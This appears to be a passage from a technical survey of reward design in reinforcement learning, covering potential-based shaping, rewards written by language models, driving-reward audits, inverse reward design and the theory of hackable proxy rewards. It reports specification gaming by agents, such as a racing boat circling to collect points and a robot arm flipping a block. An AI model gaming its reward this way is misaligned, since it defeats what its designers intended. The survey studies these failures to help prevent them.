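They also argue that matching the two directions achieves policy invariance. This is weaker than the guarantee for potential-based shaping, because two rewards can favour the same small change to the current policy and still have different optimal policies.

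The method also depends on the agent finding some task reward. Until then, every estimated task return is zero, so z_ex is zero too and gives no information about which events to reward. During the first 10,000 steps, when the boxes were empty, the method would have had no basis for rewarding the agent for opening them. The original search could find a reward for opening boxes because it compared whole lifetimes, including the half in which the boxes contained food.

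### Rewards written by language models

A language model can propose rewards that draw on general knowledge of the task, which greatly reduces the number of candidates a search has to try. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of the simulated environment, and asked it to write reward functions in code. Their program trained an agent with each reward function, measured how well the agent did the task, and gave GPT-4 a summary of the results so that it could write better reward functions. Each search had five rounds of 16 candidates, or 80 in total.

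They tested this on 29 simulated tasks, most of them in robotics, and report that the generated rewards did better than rewards written by human experts on 83% of them. Some of the successful rewards were negatively correlated with the human ones, much as the agent in the earlier example did best when its reward penalized eating fish. Because the program selected rewards by their score on the task, the method is still a search for the optimal reward, with a language model generating the candidates. It works best where simulation is fast and success is easy to measure.

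It is hard to write a formula for good driving or humanoid walking. *REvolve* (Hazra and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses people's judgments of the trained agents to decide which of the language model's rewards to keep and improve. In the paper's tests, this method did better than earlier ones on driving, humanoid walking and handling objects. However, people have to watch and compare the agents, and the search can correct only the faults these people notice.

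## From guiding the learner to stating the goal

A search for the best reward needs an objective to score the candidates, and potential-based shaping needs a task reward whose optimal policies it can preserve. Both methods therefore require the designer to have already written down what they want, and neither will correct that statement if it is wrong.

### What invariance preserves

Suppose a designer wants a clean room and gives a robot vacuum cleaner a reward of 1 for each piece of dust it picks up. If the room contains 20 pieces, cleaning it once earns 20. A robot that empties its bag onto the floor and starts again can earn 100 by cleaning the same room five times.

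Potential-based shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). Without discounting, dumping the dust is worth 80 more than cleaning once, both before and after shaping. A good potential could even help the robot discover the trick sooner.

The same is true of any task reward R that misstates what the designer wants. The invariance proof shows that guidance leaves the optimal policies for R unchanged, so if R favours the wrong policy, that policy remains optimal. Invariance lets the designer guide a learner without changing its goal, but it doesn't help the designer choose the goal.

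Even the claim about guidance needs qualification, because a potential can leave a learner stuck, and the guarantee fails if the program handles the end of an episode incorrectly. How much the argument matters in practice also depends on whether task rewards are often wrong and whether designers keep the task reward separate from the guidance.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing and used it as the reward.

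The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and keep knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. This description has some merit, since the targets lie along the route and probably guide human players around it. But the bicycle agent received its reward for progress in addition to a reward for reaching the goal, whereas OpenAI added nothing to the game's score. The score was the only specification of what the agent should achieve, so it was an incorrect task reward rather than a shaping reward.

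Trying to repair the score as if it were shaping leads to the same conclusion. If OpenAI had turned the points into a potential-based reward, their total would have been the same for every policy, so the agent would have had no reason to circle or to finish. Someone would still have had to write a reward for finishing before the points could serve as guidance.

Krakovna and colleagues also describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead. The reward specified only part of the intended result, and potential-based shaping could not have made stacking more valuable than flipping.

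### An audit of rewards for driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They judged that 13 included shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. Each is usually good advice, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

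They studied ten of the papers in detail, often by writing to the authors. Eight used shaping, but none of those eight described a separate task reward or discussed policy invariance. Designers in this sample did not separate guidance from the goal, so there was no stated optimum for a policy-invariance theorem to preserve.

Knox and colleagues then tested whether the rewards ranked obvious cases correctly. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards they could calculate this for, seven scored the car that crashed higher.

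For a finer test, they calculated how much risk each reward would accept. Let G be the total reward for a trip, and p the chance of arriving safely at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

For example, suppose the reward is 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −90 for crashing. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected reward when the probability p of arriving safely is 0.9, which means one crash for every nine safe arrivals. If each trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 95 kilometres. To raise this break-even point to a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to set the reward for a crash to about −1,000,000.

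Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed at about 2,000 times the estimated rate of drunk 16- to 17-year-old drivers in the United States would still have been acceptable.

One defence of a small crash penalty is that a large one would teach a beginner not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or treat the small penalty as temporary shaping and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The second option would keep the task reward fixed, but the agent might still struggle as the penalty rises, as agents on Montezuma's Revenge did when their exploration bonus faded.

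The audit examines which behaviour the rewards would favour, not how the trained cars drove. It also calculates returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply. Still, ranking a guaranteed crash above a parked car is a basic error, and a designer can find it with a few lines of arithmetic before training.

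### Specialists in the hungry-thirsty world

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave people a much easier problem than driving, a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry-thirsty world. The aim was again to keep the agent from being hungry, this time in episodes of 200 steps. Participants chose only four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

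The 30 participants, from four US research universities, were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had research experience or a full course in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour, and the ten whose agents performed best would earn a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants found their 6 × 6 grid hard, so the other 18 received a 4 × 4 grid.

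Booth and colleagues tested the final rewards by calculating a near-optimal policy for each, so that poor learning could not affect the results. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that did not encode the task in every layout.

One participant chose rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty, and 1 for neither. Under these rewards, the best policy was to stand at the water and keep drinking, even though each number looks sensible as a grade for its state.

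A rough calculation shows why. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step, so an agent that keeps drinking earns just under 0.2 per step. In the worst layout of the 4 × 4 grid, the food is nine steps away, and the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty again. If it gets there, it can eat for about ten steps on average and earn about 10, but it then loses 9 walking back thirsty.

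In their comments, 83% of participants graded states this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. All but one participant added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task measure alone.

Booth and colleagues also found that participants fitted their rewards to a particular learner. The researchers retrained agents with each participant's rewards, using standard versions of three algorithms: DDQN (an improved deep Q-network), and A2C and PPO, which adjust a policy directly. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had rejected a reward that did clearly better with at least one of these algorithms. With DDQN, one participant's rejected reward scored 138,092 over all of training, compared with 1,031 for the submitted one.

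The figure of 15 out of 22 depends on a generous definition of overfitting. A rejected reward counted as better if, with any one of the three algorithms, it gained 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, an average of four per episode. With several rejected rewards and three algorithms to compare, some differences this large could arise by chance.

Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence in a larger computer experiment. They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' performance on the task. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12.

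Each ranking used only ten runs per reward, so some of the reshuffling may be noise. But the most extreme cases persisted over 1,000 further runs. One reward gave average scores of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 with γ = 0.99 and 87,000 to 102,000 with γ = 0.8.

Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward relative to a particular learner, so the best reward changes with the learner. This becomes a problem when a designer also uses the tuned reward to specify the task. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend writing two rewards, one to specify the task and another as a setting that helps the chosen algorithm learn.

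### Bad rewards and bad learners

The same results also give reason to doubt that misspecification is always to blame when an agent behaves badly. The reward may be fine, but the agent may never have found the behaviour it favours, or the agent's settings may have kept it from learning. For example, one participant's reward encoded the task in the easy layouts and worked well with DDQN, which averaged 46 steps without hunger per episode, while A2C averaged almost none with the same reward.

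Knox and colleagues suggest a test that can separate the two explanations. The designer compares the return of the agent's behaviour with the return of the same behaviour without the fault, both under the reward the agent actually received. If the faulty behaviour scores higher, the reward is the cause. In the boat race, circling scored more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally, so better exploration would not have helped.

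Many papers do not give enough information for this test. Of the eight driving papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, only three reported the trained policy's return. When a car in one of the other five collides, readers cannot tell whether its reward favoured the collision or the car had not learned to avoid it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) likewise points out that some well-known examples of reward hacking are not optimal behaviour for the reward given. For example, the bicycle agent's circling may not have been optimal.

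Tuning is harder to separate from specification because the discount factor γ is formally part of the task, but designers usually choose it to make learning easier. Changing γ to improve learning therefore also changes the goal. For the soccer robot, a reward of 0.01 per touch is harmless with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 0.999 it makes vibrating beside the ball the best policy.

Better learning removes failures of exploration, but it can expose faults in the reward. Krakovna and colleagues note that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification where a weaker one would not. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the agent's reward and the designer's true measure rose together at first, but then the true measure suddenly collapsed while the reward kept rising. They also cite a study in which researchers deliberately built faulty rewards for nine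 settings, and training led to reward hacking in five.

Bad behaviour alone does not prove that the reward is bad. But poor learning can hide a bad reward, so a designer who sees good behaviour early in training cannot assume that the reward is correct.

### The written reward as evidence

If designers often write rewards that work only in some environments, an agent could treat the written reward as a clue to what the designer meant. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed this idea from Singh and colleagues' work. They define a reward design problem by four things:

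- the true reward r∗, which measures what the designer wants
- a model of the environment in which the designer expects the agent to work
- a set of rewards the designer could write, called proxy rewards
- a model of how the agent behaves when given each proxy reward

The designer's task is to choose the proxy reward that leads the agent to behave best as measured by r∗, the designer's own measure. Singh and colleagues introduced this separation between the agent's reward and the designer's measure to make up for the agent's limits. In inverse reward design, the two differ because the designer is limited and makes mistakes.

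The agent then works backwards from the proxy to the true reward. It assumes that the designer tested the proxy, at least in thought, in the training environment and was reasonably good at choosing one that worked there:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

A larger β means the agent assumes a more skilled designer. The agent uses Bayes' rule to convert these probabilities into a probability for each possible true reward.

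Suppose a designer can write one of two proxies for a delivery robot. One sends it along an eight-step dirt path, and the other along a five-step route that crosses three squares of grass. The designer writes the dirt-path proxy. If the true reward is −1 per step and a further −3 per square of grass, the dirt path is worth −8 and the grass route −14. With β = 1, the designer would then write the dirt-path proxy with a probability of about 0.998. If the designer does not mind grass, the grass route is worth −5, and the probability is about 0.047. Seeing the dirt-path proxy therefore raises the robot's odds that the designer dislikes grass by a factor of about 21.

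Suppose the robot meets lava, which was not in the training environment. Both proxies would have produced equally good behaviour in training whether the true penalty for lava is 0 or 50, so the designer's choice is no evidence of what that penalty is. The robot should remain as uncertain about it as before, even if the written reward sets the penalty at 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues handled the robot's uncertainty by making it plan for the worst plausible reward. For example, a direct route might take four steps and cross one square of lava, while a detour takes eight steps. A robot that takes the proxy reward literally values the direct route at −4 and the detour at −8, so it prefers the direct route. In the worst case, the direct route is worth −54, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

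They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In one test, the robot had a separate indicator for lava, but the proxy reward had never needed to account for lava. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every type of terrain in training, but on the test map one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. In both tests, the robot that inferred the true reward entered the lava less often than the one that took the proxy literally, and in the second it headed for a target that both sensors registered as one.

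In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still worked well when the proxy was a direct function of these numbers. Both robots did worse when the program first sorted each square into one of the three known types. The literal robot did worse because the program could classify lava as a target, and the other robot did worse because the sorting made the true reward harder to infer.

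The method has several limitations. The robot must solve a planning problem for many possible rewards, which is slow in large environments. It avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad, so it would also walk around a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the method without outside designers, drawing the proxies at random in the simpler tests and choosing the proxy themselves in the harder version.

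Booth and colleagues provide some of the missing human evidence. Eleven of their 30 participants wrote rewards that worked when food and water were close together but failed when they were far apart, the kind of error inverse reward design is meant to correct. But five wrote rewards that failed even when food and water were close together, where the method assumes designers do fairly well. The method also assumes that the designer's intended learner is known, which matters if designers tune rewards to one algorithm.

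An accidental potential-based shaping term in the written reward would do no harm here, unlike most other mistakes. The inference depends on the proxy reward only through the behaviour it produces, and such a term does not change the behaviour of an agent that plans well.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each, and the program uses them all as evidence about a single true reward. This is less work for the designer than finding one reward that suits every environment.

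### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when it is completely safe to train on a proxy reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, a policy change that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Suppose cleaning the attic is truly worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy is safe because, although it values all rooms equally, it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning the kitchen alone, while the true values are 2.5 and 3.

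This robot chooses among only eight fixed policies. For any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. But learning agents usually choose actions with some randomness, so their policies can vary continuously. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all such policies are possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

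The reason is easiest to see for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and follow one of two policies for the whole episode. Suppose three policies have these values:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 6 | 3 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between best and worst | 5 | 5 |

The proxy ranks the first three policies correctly. But the middle policy has a true value of 6 and the coin toss 5, while the proxy gives the middle policy 3 and the coin toss 5. To rule out every such reversal, the proxy has to match the relative sizes of the true differences between policies as well as their order. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for ordinary policies, which randomise separately at each step. It still holds if the agent considers only policies that are almost optimal for the proxy, or only those that are almost free of randomness.

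Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe all the rewards that meet this standard. In a given environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of adding a potential-based reward, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Together, the two theorems show that potential-based shaping is also one of the few ways a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be completely safe.

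A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking, because the agent may never encounter the policies that the proxy and the true reward rank differently. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It would count a dishwashing reward as hackable because the reward ranks solving climate change below washing dishes, although an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change.

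*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking then means that a policy trained on the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. A trained car would meet this definition if it drove worse than people typically do, but not if it drove only slightly worse than the ideal.

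Work on repairing rewards has adopted this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for a repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy does. This is evidence that a weaker kind of safety is achievable in theory, but it does not show how often current systems hack their rewards.

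### What behaviour cannot reveal

A designer can have a program learn a reward from people instead of writing one by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program searches for a reward that would explain a person's observed behaviour. Another common method is to show people pairs of attempts at a task and ask which is better.

Shaping theory sets a limit on what these methods can learn. If adding a potential does not change how an expert acts, watching the expert cannot reveal whether it was added. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies exactly what remains unknown even with unlimited data. For an expert who usually takes good actions and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, two things remain unknown: what potential, if any, has been added, and how a given average reward for an action is divided among its possible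 outcomes. An expert who never makes a mistake reveals less, because the data do not show how bad the rejected actions would have been.

Comparisons between whole attempts also cannot determine a potential that has the same value in every starting state. Such a potential changes every attempt's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which attempt people prefer.

Comparisons between short fragments can provide more information. A potential adds γᵏΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the total for a k-step fragment from s to s', an amount that depends on where the fragment starts and ends. If people choose according to the reward within each fragment, and make more mistakes when the totals are close, the program can in principle identify the reward of every possible step. But if they favour fragments that end in a promising position, the program will learn a reward that includes a potential.

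This ambiguity doesn't matter if the agent uses the learned reward in the same environment with the same discount factor, but it can matter if the designer reuses the reward elsewhere. Adding a potential-based term preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, but moving reward between outcomes can change which policies are optimal when those probabilities change.

Suppose crossing a bridge succeeds 90% of the time, and the true reward is 1 for reaching the other side and −5 for falling into the river. The average reward for crossing is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A program that only watches people cross could just as well conclude that both outcomes are worth 0.4. If the bridge later rots and half of all attempts fail, the true average falls to −2, but the learned reward for crossing is still 0.4. An agent following the learned reward would cross even if it could stay where it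 is for a reward of 0, which would be the better choice. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that errors of this kind can be arbitrarily large.

The same paper shows that potentials cause problems when the discount factor changes. Suppose the learned reward contains a potential of −10 in a waiting room and 0 at the exit, calculated with γ = 0.9. This potential adds a reward of 1 for each step the agent waits and 10 when it leaves. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever and leaving are both worth 10, so the potential gives neither choice an advantage. If the designer reuses the reward with γ = 0.99, waiting forever is worth 100, while leaving is still worth 10. The agent will then keep waiting unless the task reward for leaving is more than 90.
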